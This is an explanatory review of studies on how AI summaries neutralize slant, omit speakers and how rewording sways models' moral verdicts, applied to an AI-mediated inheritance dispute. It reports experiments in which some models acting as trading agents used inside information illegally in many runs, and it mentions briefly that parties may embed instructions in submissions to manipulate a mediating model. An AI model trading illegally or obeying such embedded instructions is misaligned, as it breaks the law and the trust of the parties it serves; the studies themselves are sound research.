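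GPT-5.2's ratings of slant matched human ratings for 80% of the texts in a sample of 25 articles and their 75 summaries. Its mistakes could exaggerate how much slant the browser removes. For example, if it rated a neutral article as left-leaning and correctly rated the summary as neutral, the browser would seem to have removed a slant that the article didn't have.

The browsers toned down anger more than slant. Their summaries were less angry than the original for 56.1% of articles that expressed anger, and more impersonal for 72.7% of articles with a personal tone. The summaries tended to lose both anger and slant, whereas the AI-written paragraphs in the British study seemed less angry but more extreme. This may be because the browsers' task was to report an article, not to argue a case.

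On average, 14.7% of the sentences in a summary also added something that the article neither supported nor contradicted, often accurate background information. Such background may help someone reading the news, but in a summary of a party's statement, it would attribute to the party facts that they never put forward.

*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger pull towards the centre. Nine models summarised 1,000 news articles, with equal numbers labelled left, centre and right. Each model wrote four summaries of every article, each about 100 tokens (word-sized pieces of text) long: a faithful one, a centrist one, one from the left and one from the right. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the nine models, then labelled every summary.

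When the prompt asked for a right-leaning summary, the judge labelled 83% of Grok 4's summaries as right-leaning, 61% of GPT-5's and 7% of Qwen 3's. It labelled most of the others as centrist. The researchers call this centre-collapse and suggest that cautious safety training may cause it, though they did not compare models with and without such training. These results show how readily a model will slant a text on request, not whether it preserves a slant already in the text.

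The faithful summaries are the relevant test for drift. Even for Grok 4, the best model in this condition, the judge's label matched the original article's label only 44% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, was not much better at labelling full articles. In another part of the study, it labelled 12,000 originals with a Cohen's kappa of 0.205, which is about 47% correct with equal numbers in each class. It also labelled too many of those articles as centrist. Most of the apparent drift in the faithful summaries could therefore come from the judge.

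Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, found almost the opposite. They asked 13 open-weight models to combine several articles about the same event into one summary. Their collection has 742 articles on 181 events, with left, centre and right outlets covering every event. In one test, the models received equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, so an even-handed summary should have been about a third each. The table shows the proportions a classifier found for some of the models.

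| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 41.4% | 21.1% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.1% | 9.3% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.2% | 6.8% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.2% | 5.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 54.1% | 6.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 26.6% | 22.3% | 51.1% |

Political lean differs between model families and sometimes between sizes of the same model. The larger Gemma models and the largest Qwen model lean right, while the smallest Qwen model leans left. All 13 models have too little centrist content, between 4.1% and 22.3%.

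### Why the results disagree

The models used to judge political leaning may explain much of the conflict. Huang and colleagues used a small classifier trained on the same collection of labelled news articles from which Kennedy and colleagues drew theirs. Gemini 3 Pro labelled too many of these articles as centrist, while the classifier found hardly any centrist content in the summaries. Running the classifier on reports from centrist outlets would be a useful check. If it found little centrist content there either, the shortage in the summaries would be due to the classifier and not the summarizing models.

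Summarizing several articles also differs from summarizing one. Suppose a summary of several articles reads: "Supporters called the bill a victory for working families. Opponents called it an attack on small businesses." A classifier might reasonably label one sentence left-leaning, the other right-leaning and neither centrist, but many readers would call the summary balanced. A model summarizing a single partisan article has no opposing view to report, so it can produce a balanced text only by weakening the article's view.

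A fourth test started from neutral material and found very little political lean. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, had four models write neutral summaries of 1,018 reports from centrist outlets. They compared the embeddings of these summaries with those of left-leaning and right-leaning reports on the same events. Most summaries were about equally close to both. Gemini's were slightly closer to the right-leaning reports than the other models' were, but the largest difference, between Gemini and GPT, was only 0.005 in similarity. This test could not detect whether a model neutralizes partisan writing, because the source and the instruction were already neutral.

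The browser audit comes closest of the four studies to measuring drift, because it rates each article and its summary on the same scale. Its ratings suggest that summaries shift moderately towards the centre from both sides, with Edge as a partial exception. The leans of the model families are less certain, since they depend on where a classifier places the centre.

Huang and colleagues also tried prompts that asked for fairness. A prompt with step-by-step guidelines improved the summaries most consistently, but in all three model families the fairness prompts made the summaries leave out more of the people and organizations named in the sources.

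### Speakers missing from parliamentary summaries

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) measured whose contributions models leave out when they summarize debates. The study used 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates in 2005 and 2006, a period for which official translations of the transcripts are available. Five models summarized each debate twice, once from the original languages and once from the English translation.

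Ordinary measures of summary quality compare a whole summary with its whole source, so they can miss a serious error about one person. Researchers illustrate this with an invented debate on office spending, in which John wants more doughnuts, Paul thinks they are a waste of money and Ringo prefers pastries. A standard similarity measure scores a summary that swaps John's and Paul's opinions at 0.72, but an accurate paraphrase at only 0.62.

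Their own method checks each speaker separately. Another model, Qwen3, reads only the summary and writes down everything it can find about what a given speaker said. A program then compares this reconstruction with the original speech. The summary has omitted the speech if much of it is missing from the reconstruction, and misstated it if the reconstruction contains things the speaker never said. With this method, the swapped summary scores 0.50 and the accurate paraphrase 0.56. Three experts checked Qwen3's reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate.

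Speaking order mattered most. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 represented the earliest speakers best, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured the last ones and omitted many in the middle. GPT-5 represented speakers almost evenly. Instructing the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change this pattern.

Dividing the task into steps helped. A model first summarized each speech separately under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and then combined the summaries. In a longer version, the model grouped the material from all the speakers by heading before combining it. This version reduced the effect of speaking order in every model. GPT-5 and the two Claude models summarized the very first speakers somewhat less accurately and those in the middle more accurately.

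Order did not matter in the study of multi-article news summaries, perhaps because each event had only about four articles, totaling fewer than 5,000 words. If length explains the difference from parliamentary debates, order should not affect a summary of two short statements about a house. But a summary of a long hearing could leave out a grievance that a party raised halfway through.

Speakers of languages other than English also fared worse in the Claude summaries. Having Claude work in steps mostly didn't help them, and using official translations did not remove the disadvantage. Part of the disadvantage may come from the translations, which often passed through a third language, or from the comparison program, which is less reliable for less common languages.

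The Claude models also covered speeches by left-of-centre parties more fully than those by other parties. Phi-4 showed the same pattern once the stepwise method made it ignore fewer speakers. The difference was mainly in omission, so summaries were more likely to leave out part of another party's argument than to credit its speaker with something they never said. The study's measure somewhat exaggerates this contrast because it counts speakers the summary ignores as not misstated. The study also can't rule out that left-of-centre speeches were easier to summarize, for example because they contained more concrete proposals.

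Cunningham and colleagues did not measure merging separately. If a summary reads "several members opposed the proposal", Qwen3 can't assign that opposition to any particular member, so the method would probably count it as an omission. The merged sentence may be enough for a reader who wants to know the outcome of a debate, but it would be less useful to a mediator who has to find out what each opponent would accept.

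### Minority views among citizens

Governments and citizens' assemblies may ask a model to summarize hundreds of written opinions, which can't be done without merging them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test of 18 models on this task. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary, including how well it represented them.

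The researchers used these ratings to train a model that scores a summary from 0 to 1 against a single person's opinion. Its scores correlated at about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. It is still an unreliable guide to any one person's reaction.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 further opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from what they thought most Americans believed. Every model's summaries represented those who answered yes less well than the rest. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the average scores of the best and worst models on the main task differed by 0.07.

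People can feel alone in an opinion that is actually common, so the researchers also looked for opinions with unusual content. They grouped the opinions on tariffs by stance and the opinions on AI by topic, then used a program to find the texts in each group that had few others close to them in meaning. One participant, for example, argued that tariffs help to restart public conversations about race. These unusual opinions scored lower for most models, by 0.03 on average for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. When the researchers drew groups of the same size at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

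On tariffs, people in this second group agreed with many others but for an uncommon reason. A summary that counts supporters and opponents correctly can still leave out that reason, just as the sentence about the relatives left out the aunt's promise. Asking people whether their opinion is unusual would not identify this group, because it overlapped by less than 10% with the group who felt alone in their views. Many who felt alone had expressed a common view, sometimes hesitantly, and people with rare reasons usually didn't know their reasons were rare.

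The judge model may make the problem look worse than it is. Rare arguments were presumably rare in its training data too, so it may miss them when a summary does include them. It is also debatable whether a summary of 1,000 opinions should represent each of them equally well, because giving every unusual argument as much space as a common one would mislead readers about what the group thinks.

That defence doesn't apply to a dispute between two people, where each person's reason matters even if few others would share it. If most quarrels about nursing a parent are about fair reward, a model may be more likely to leave out an appeal to a son's duty because it is unusual. The two people could catch the omission if they saw the summary in time, as they would in systems that revise a group's statement after its members criticize it.

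### Who benefits from neutral wording

Neutralization can be an improvement for people who read the news to find out what happened. Xia and colleagues point out that highly partisan news increases polarization, and that negative reporting reduces well-being and drives many people away from news. A summary without the reporter's slant gives these readers the events and lets them form their own opinions.

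Liscio and colleagues also see a drawback to removing moral framing, since a journalist's choice of words can convey how urgent or important an event is. Some scholars argue that readers can spot a journalist's bias more easily when the journalist evaluates events openly. But the researchers recognize that preserving the framing may reinforce stereotypes or polarize readers. They propose showing readers a neutral summary beside one that keeps the framing.

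The effect of neutralizing a moral word also depends on whose word it is. If a reporter calls a plan disgraceful, removing the word takes out the reporter's opinion and leaves the facts about the plan. But if the reporter writes that environmental groups called the plan disgraceful, their condemnation is one of the facts, and even a reader who wants only facts should want to know about it. The moral judgments in a party's statement to a mediator are also facts to report. The dispute is about the sibling's judgment of the brother, so a summary without that judgment omits the subject of the dispute.

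Neutral summaries can put a furious party and a calm one on an equal footing, which is why a mediator might prefer them, but only if they remove only the anger from what each party says. Suppose two siblings are in a dispute. The brother's case rests on their father's will and a folder of receipts, and a neutral summary can include all of it because none of it depends on charged words. The other sibling's case rests on the claim that the brother abandoned their father, and the same neutral style would remove most of it.

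## How much wording changes a model's moral judgment

Drift in a submission affects the outcome only if the model that reads it responds to wording. A paraphraser could misrepresent the sibling by replacing "shameful" with "may not reflect this contribution", and the AI mediator might still propose the same division of the house as it would have from the original. Human readers do respond to wording, and so did the AI reviewers that marked down hesitant scientific papers. For moral judgments the evidence is mixed. Rewording made little difference in some tests and reversed the decision in others, and some models hardly reacted when an edit changed what a sentence meant.

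### Separating wording from chance

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can give two different verdicts on the same text. If it changes its verdict on 8% of texts after a paraphrase, the paraphrase may have caused all of those changes or none. Researchers can find out by running the unchanged texts again and counting how often the verdict changes. This rate is the retest baseline, and only a higher rate after paraphrasing is evidence that wording matters.

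*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) used such a baseline to test medical advice. Each of the 50 cases has two defensible recommendations. In one, a very premature baby has severe bleeding in the brain, and the choice is between continuing intensive care and providing only comfort. GPT-5.2 separated each case into neutral facts and value-laden phrases, such as a patient's stated wish. The researchers then generated ten paraphrases of each phrase at five intensities, from changing about a fifth of the words to changing all of them, and put each paraphrase back into the case, leaving the rest unchanged.

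Three frontier models from the winter of 2025–26 (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judged every version ten times. The flip rate is the share of answers that differ from the model's usual choice on the original.

| Version of the case | Average flip rate |
|---|---|
| Original, run again | 3% |
| Paraphrased, at any of the five intensities | Below 9% |
| Value reversed | 23% |

In the reversed versions, a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other. Without this control, the low rates for paraphrases could mean that the models ignored the phrases.

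Chandak and colleagues describe the paraphrase rates as statistically indistinguishable from the baseline, but this may understate the effect of paraphrasing. Their test compares the ranks of the flip rates. If most cases had no flips in either condition, the test could easily miss an effect concentrated in a few cases. They also changed one phrase at a time, while a sanitizing paraphraser would rewrite the whole submission.

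### Edits to everyday conflicts

The conflicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, are closer to the siblings' quarrel. The researchers took 2,939 posts from early 2025 on r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask for verdicts on their own conflicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash edited each post in eleven ways, which fall into three groups:

- Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as the weather.
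- Point-of-view edits retold the post in the third person, or kept the first person but removed the forum's own language.
- Persuasive cues added a line such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts and judged that all kept the core conflict. Four models from late 2024 and early 2025 then judged who was to blame: the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one. They could also give no verdict. The table shows how often an edit changed the verdict. The last column gives the share of original posts on which three runs of the same model did not all agree.

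| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasive cues | Runs on the original disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Surface edits seem to change some verdicts, though not many. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect as noise because the verdict differed from the original majority for 7.5% of edited posts, while repeated runs disagreed for 8.3% of original posts. But these figures aren't directly comparable, because each original post had three runs in which a disagreement could appear and each edited post had only one. A single new run on the original post would probably differ from the majority verdict in about 3–6% of cases, which is less than the 7.5% for edited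 posts.

The point-of-view edits had a much larger effect, but the change of narrator explains only part of it. Retelling the post in the third person, with "the main person" in place of "I", flipped 27.3% of verdicts, while the edit that kept the "I" flipped 21.3%. That second edit changed the closing question to "Am I at fault?", which may deserve a different answer, since a person can be at fault without being an asshole. According to the paper, the models' instructions were also tailored to each format, which may have caused some of the flips. The researchers acknowledge that these rewrites can alter how deliberate an act seems or how close the people are to each other.

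These doubts matter less for a paraphraser, which would probably make several of the same changes at once. It would remove slang and might turn "I nursed him" into "one sibling provided most of the care". In the Reddit posts, such edits moved verdicts away from blaming one person and towards blaming everyone or no one. If a mediating model reacted the same way, it would be more likely to treat the neglect of the father as both children's failing.

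The persuasive cues did not always work as intended. In one post, a man asked whether he had been wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. When Gemini replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. Across all the posts, such self-justification increased verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, compared with 4.3 points for adding that other people blamed the narrator. A paraphraser that removed such self-justification would therefore tend to help the narrator. But some cues also add relevant facts, such as an admission that the narrator has reacted this way before, and a changed verdict may then be correct.

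Emotional wording alone can change a model's moral judgment. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), adding negative emotion to a situation generally made models rate the act as less acceptable, and adding positive emotion did the opposite. Ratings from Llama 3.1 8B moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale in over 20% of cases with added negative emotion, but those from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely changed much. Removing the anger from a submission may therefore affect a recent mediating model's judgment less than a small, older model's.

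The mediator's instructions could matter as much as the submission. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, which holds a model's standing instructions, 22.5% of verdicts on unedited posts changed. When they asked for the explanation before the verdict, 22.8% changed. With no instructions, the models tended to offer supportive advice, and the share of responses blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%.

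These figures come from a sample with equal numbers of each verdict, so it contains more unstable cases than the full collection, where most verdicts blamed the other person and rarely changed. Two human annotators also agreed on only 66% of the free-form responses they classified. Even so, an operator could not assume that a mediator tested with one set of instructions would behave the same way with another. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that judgments about persuasion also changed when models answered as an observer instead of in the first person.

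### When rewording reverses a decision

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) reports the strongest effects. In its preliminary test, a model acting as a trading agent had to decide whether to use inside information. The researchers varied incidental features such as names, formatting and sentence structure, and ran every version 300 times on each of seven models released between late 2024 and August 2025.

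They measured the effects with Cramér's V, which runs from 0, where the wording has no relation to the decision, to 1, where it determines the decision completely. For a decision with two possible outcomes,

V = √(χ² / *n*)

where *n* is the number of trials and χ² grows as the results depart from what we would expect if wording made no difference. Suppose a model trades illegally in 23% of runs with one wording and 76% with another, with equal numbers of runs for each. V is then about 0.53.

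In four models (Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 3), changing the wording and sentence structure gave an average V above 0.53. Changing the name of the agent or its manager had a much weaker effect (V between 0.11 and 0.16). Llama's rate of illegal trading ranged from 0% to 88.7% across all the versions. Repeated batches of 300 identical runs differed by only 3 to 10 percentage points, so chance can't explain a range that wide.

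The other three models, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B, never traded illegally in 27,000 trials. Libert and colleagues suggest that the models may firmly reject insider trading however it is described, or that they may have learned in training to recognize this scenario, which other researchers had already published. Even a firm rejection of insider trading would be little evidence of how they handle a case where both sides have a good argument.

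The researchers therefore wrote three new scenarios in which either decision was defensible. In one, a model monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review before acting. They wrote five full paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of severity and ran each version 100 times on nine models, most of them newer than the first seven. At one level of severity, changing only the paraphrase moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's decision rate by 99 percentage points. GPT-5.4's largest gap was 97 points, and eight of the nine models had a gap above 50 points.

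These are each model's worst results among fifteen combinations of scenario and severity, so they exaggerate the usual effect. Llama 3.3, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly varied on the chemical leak. Chandak and colleagues instead averaged over 50 cases and changed only one phrase at a time. Both results can be true if rewording usually does little but occasionally reverses a decision.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that a model was more likely to change its verdict after an edit if its verdict had also varied when it judged the original repeatedly. The correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.49 across the four models, so repeated runs can identify in advance some of the cases in which an edit would change the verdict, but not all of them. A gap of 99 points means that Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always made one decision with one paraphrase and almost always the opposite decision with another.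 Anyone who repeated only one of those versions would have concluded that the model was certain.

Human disagreement also doesn't reliably predict how easily a model is swayed. In the clinical study, models usually repeated the same recommendation even when physicians were sharply divided, and variation in the models' answers was almost unrelated to variation in the physicians'.

Replacing the model can also change decisions. Chandak and colleagues reran their 50 original cases with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of them. The newer model was more consistent across repeated runs, but the researchers did not repeat the paraphrase test with it.

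### Edits that change the meaning but not the rating

A mediating model should respond when a single word alters a claim, but not when a paraphrase preserves its meaning. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested whether models respond to such changes in meaning. They took 30 short descriptions of behaviour from earlier psychology studies and edited each one slightly to change its meaning. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the edited set from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both sets ten times each.

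| Behaviour (original / edited) | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame / shave him | −2.94 / +0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 / +1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | +2.60 / −1.35 | +3.86 / +3.81 |
| Spending federal taxes on a politician's own home / city | −3.09 / −0.01 | −3.88 / −3.63 |

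People's average ratings changed by 2.20 points per item. GPT-4o-mini's changed by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75 and Llama 3.1's by 1.18. CENTAUR, a version of Llama trained on millions of human responses from psychology experiments, was only slightly closer to people, at 1.25.

The edit reversed the average human rating for eight of the 30 items, from ethical to unethical or the reverse, and moved the other averages closer to neutral. GPT-4o-mini's judgment never reversed. All four models had agreed with people almost perfectly on the unedited items, so a test using only those items would not have revealed the problem.

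The human ratings are imperfect. People rated helping a man in a wheelchair "into" a busy intersection at +1.76, perhaps because some read "into" as "across". The models may also have treated odd words as typing errors, despite instructions not to. Schröder and colleagues think the models respond to how closely a text resembles familiar wording and give too little weight to its meaning.

If a mediating model responded mainly to how similar sentences look, the sibling could lose an important point even when the paraphrase was accurate. "My brother visited our father every week to borrow money" resembles a sentence about a devoted son, so the model might count the visits in the brother's favour. It might also treat "to borrow money" and "to bring money" as nearly equivalent, in which case neither a paraphraser's mistake nor the sibling's correction of it would have much effect on the settlement.

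All four models date from 2024 or earlier or, like CENTAUR, build on a model from that period. Newer models respond to changes of meaning at least sometimes. In the clinical study, reversing the values raised the flip rate to 23%, well above the rate for paraphrases. The recommendation still stayed the same in most runs, which could be reasonable, since the other facts and values in the case had not changed. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested 22 models with changes of context known to alter people's moral judgments. Most of the models also changed their judgments, but not in response to the same changes as people.

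### From one narrator to two parties

On this evidence, a paraphrase would probably leave a recent model's judgment unchanged in most cases but could reverse it in some, and neither the parties nor the mediator's operator could reliably tell which. The operator therefore can't assume that small drift is harmless, or that the mediator will notice every distinction an accurate paraphrase preserves.

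None of the four main studies tested a dispute between two parties. A Reddit post gives the model only one person's account. In mediation, the brother could answer that he paid the bills or that their father had sent him away. His reply might make the mediator rely less on the sibling's wording of the accusation. It would also give the paraphraser a second text to alter, and the changes to the two texts could offset each other or both favour the same side.

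A mediator's task is also different. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), a buyer and a seller negotiate over issues such as whether to retract a statement or apologize. The mediator can see how much each side cares about each issue, and it decides when to intervene and what to say, not who is at fault.

A model acting as mediator may still be influenced by its view of the parties' motives when it suggests what to do. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) found that models broadly matched some of people's overall judgments of whistleblowers but saw the whistleblowers' disclosures as less hostile and more public-spirited than people did. Similarly, a paraphrase could leave the mediator's verdict on the brother unchanged but alter its idea of why he stayed away, which could make it more or less likely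 to suggest an apology.

Flip rates would also miss a smaller effect on the settlement, such as an offer of 55% of the house instead of 60%.

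## Rewriting both parties' statements before an AI mediator weighs them

A mediator compares two accounts of the same dispute, so a paraphraser can help the brother just by weakening what the sibling wrote.

### From submission to proposal

Each party first submits a statement. The sibling has written that the brother abandoned their father and that an equal split would be shameful. Suppose the brother writes: "I was never welcome in that house. I paid Dad's bills for three years, and now I'm supposed to be ashamed? Half each is fair."

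The paraphraser rewrites each submission separately. The mediator, which is another model, reads only the results:

- "One sibling provided most of the care and feels an equal division may not reflect this contribution."
- "The other sibling contributed financially and would prefer an equal division."

The mediator weighs these two sentences and proposes a split, perhaps 55% of the house for the sibling who did the nursing. The parties then accept or reject the proposal.

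Either rewrite might pass as a reasonable short version of its original, but together they turn a quarrel about who wronged whom into one about who contributed more. A mediator who read "abandoned" and "never welcome" in the original statements would probably ask why the brother stayed away, but nothing in the rewrites prompts that question.

In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) describe AI legal mediation, a similar arrangement without the rewriting step. A model takes the place of a human judge, processes both parties' documents and proposes a solution, which may be binding or only a recommendation. They place this use in the high-risk category of the European Union's AI Act. A party can refuse a settlement that rests on a bad paraphrase only if the result is a recommendation.

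### The case for rewriting

The most obvious reason to rewrite the parties' statements is to remove abuse. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* reviews research in which people in a dispute answered anger with anger until neither would compromise. It also cites research in which online disputes were less likely to end in agreement when one person used negative emotion to attack the other.

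That research is about people who read each other's messages. In the chain, only the mediator reads the sibling's submission, so an insult in it can't provoke the brother. The main risk is that emotional wording sways the mediator's judgment, as it does with some models. The argument from abuse is therefore stronger for a chat between the parties than for a private submission.

Removing anger also has a drawback that practising mediators recognize. In a survey cited in the same paper, most professional mediators said they encourage people to express emotion freely. Other researchers quoted in the paper see emotion as the way to discover which values a conflict threatens. The sibling's fury, for example, shows that the grievance is about more than a percentage of the house.

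Rewriting might also reduce the better writer's advantage. An AI mediator might otherwise mark down hesitant writers, and AI assistance raised apparent confidence most in their paragraphs.

But a paraphraser can improve only what a party thought to include. Someone with a lawyer will mention the dates, the receipts and the will, while a less practised writer may leave out their best argument. After rewriting, both statements will be equally fluent, and the mediator may judge the less complete one to be the weaker case even though its author just didn't know what to include.

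Spoken mediation has a similar problem. In *Practice and Paradox*, Cobb and Rifkin (1991) drew on recordings of community mediation in western Massachusetts and found that in 24 of 30 cases, the second person to speak simply denied the first person's story. They took this to mean that one speaker often can't establish their own legitimacy. A paraphraser could make a denial more polite, but it couldn't supply the story the second person never told. Asking both parties to write before either has seen the other's account would probably help more.

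Finally, a rewrite might remove instructions that a party has embedded in a submission to influence the mediating model.

### What the experiments did with the parties' words

The rewording feature in *LLMediator* is the closest thing to a sanitizing paraphraser in the research on AI mediation. The prototype scans each message for inflammatory words. If it finds any, or if a user requests a rewording, it prompts GPT-4 for an alternative that keeps the content but is "less confrontational and more encouraging for an amicable settlement".

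Those aims can conflict. A tenant who has given up on negotiation and plans to sue can't sound encouraging about a settlement without misrepresenting that plan. The paper includes three more examples of rewording, and the table quotes part of each.

| Dispute | Original | Reworded by GPT-4 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water leak | "Fix it or I will see you in court!" | "It would be great if we could find a solution" | An ultimatum became a wish |
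| Unpaid loan | "You are the worst friend ever, we are done!" | "As friends, let's discuss this issue" | The end of a friendship became an appeal to it |
| Overhanging tree | "I told you that the tree was hanging over my lawn" | "I noticed on April 3rd that the tree was overhanging my lawn" | A warning to the neighbour became an observation |

The designers thought GPT-4 appeared to keep the important elements of a message, but they only inspected examples and took no measurements. In the loan dispute, the lender has just ended a friendship that the rewording still attributes to them. In the tree dispute, the writer later cut the tree down, so whether they had told the neighbour about it matters a great deal. The new version has only the phrase "despite addressing the issue", which doesn't make clear that the writer spoke to anyone.

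LLMediator limits the harm from such mistakes by letting the sender use the new version, edit it or keep the original. The designers considered sending the reworded message straight to the other party but decided against it because inaccuracies could cause misunderstandings and senders might resent losing control of their own words. They also asked whether it is fair to attribute words to someone who didn't write them.

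A sanitizing paraphraser takes the option they rejected, and it also makes errors harder to catch. If GPT-4 misreports the warning about the tree, the neighbour, who was part of the conversation, may notice. A mediator wasn't there, so it has nothing to compare the rewrite with.

Letting the sender decide whether to use the rewrite protects a party who wants to be understood, but a party who wants to manipulate the mediator will send the original. The designers cite a Twitter trial in which 34% of users who were asked to reconsider an offensive reply rewrote it or didn't send it, so most sent what they had first written. An operator who wants to stop deliberate manipulation therefore has a reason to make rewriting compulsory, but that would take away the author's chance to correct the rewrite.

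Other experiments gave the mediating model the parties' own words. *Robots in the Middle* used 50 invented disputes of four messages each, some with threats and strong emotion. GPT-4o chose what kind of intervention to make, such as calming the parties or asking for information. Evaluators who didn't know which choice came from a person rated the model's as equal or better in 62% of disputes. GPT-4o also wrote messages for the kinds of intervention that people had chosen, and evaluators rated these as equal to or better than human messages in 84% of disputes. They rated its messages equal or better on neutrality at least 80% of the time.

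The human competitors were the paper's own authors, none of whom had experience as a mediator, so the comparison is a weak test. The result still suggests that a model can respond evenly to angry messages that nobody has rewritten. But none of the invented parties was described as trying to manipulate the mediator, so the result is weak evidence on whether rewriting is needed to prevent manipulation.

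In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, 164 people played an online seller in a quarrel over a basketball jersey, always against a buyer played by GPT-4o. They had an AI mediator, a human mediator without professional experience, or no mediator. In the AI condition, GPT-5-mini read each message as it arrived and rated the need to step in from 1 to 10. If the rating was above 7, GPT-5 wrote a message. The study found that the AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human ones and suggested more trade-offs. It found weaker evidence that they also helped the parties find deals that benefited both.

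The buyer was always a model, so the study can't show how two angry people would react. But its AI mediators calmed disputes without a paraphraser rewriting the statements first. They could also see how each seller had divided 100 points among the issues, including an apology, and a paraphraser wouldn't have changed those numbers. If the sibling could give 60 points to an admission of fault and 40 to the house, those points would show the mediator that money alone was a poor offer, however badly the paraphraser had distorted the word "abandoned".

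*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that helps people prepare before they meet the other side. It has separate components for prediction, dialogue, critique and summarization, and it then generates a report so that a person can oversee the process. Two studies compared the system with a human mediator in preparing people for a conflict between roommates. A summary in the report could drop a reason or soften an accusation, as other summaries do, but the human mediator still meets the parties and can hear the accusation from them.

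No published experiment appears to have tested the whole process, in which a language model paraphrases both parties' submissions and an AI mediator then makes a proposal. A direct test would give the same mediator the original and paraphrased versions of the same disputes and compare its proposals. Repeated runs on the original submissions would serve as a baseline, showing how much the proposals vary without any rewriting.

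Simulated disputes are an easy way to start. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), language models play the disputants. Each one accepts or rejects the final proposal or remains undecided, gives a reason and rates its satisfaction. Adding a paraphraser to such a simulation could show whether proposals move towards one side. It would be weaker evidence about whether people feel misrepresented, because the models haven't lived through the disputes they act out.

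### The arithmetic of a pull on both parties

Without a direct test, a formula can at least show how the same rewriting rule might treat two parties differently. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* uses this one:

*y* = *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν

As in the paper's measurements of tilt, *x* is the original's stance, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and *y* is the rewrite's. The model's neutral point is ν (nu), and the strength of the pull towards it is 1 − *m*, where *m* is between 0 and 1. With *m* = 0.8, the rewrite's stance is a weighted average of the author's stance (80%) and the model's neutral point (20%).

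Tsirtsis and colleagues devised the formula for a social network, where they compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who pushes everyone toward the same opinion. The short calculation below applies it to two parties in a dispute, which they did not do. The stances and the values of *m* and ν are invented.

Let the question be whether the sibling who nursed the father should get the larger share of the house. The sibling is at 0.9 and the brother at 0.1, so the midpoint between them is 0.50. With *m* = 0.8 and ν = 0.6, the rewrites have these stances:

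- Sibling: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84
- Brother: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20

The sibling's stance has moved by 0.06 and the brother's by 0.10, because the brother started further from the neutral point. A mediator that chose the midpoint, now 0.52, would slightly favor the sibling, although neither party has conceded anything.

The effect grows if a text is rewritten several times, for example if one model paraphrases a submission, another summarizes the paraphrase and a third condenses the case file. If the models all have the same *m* and ν, each rewrite removes a fifth of the remaining distance to the neutral point, and after *n* rewrites the stance is ν + *m*ⁿ(*x* − ν).

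| Stage | Sibling | Brother | Midpoint | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| One rewrite, ν = 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
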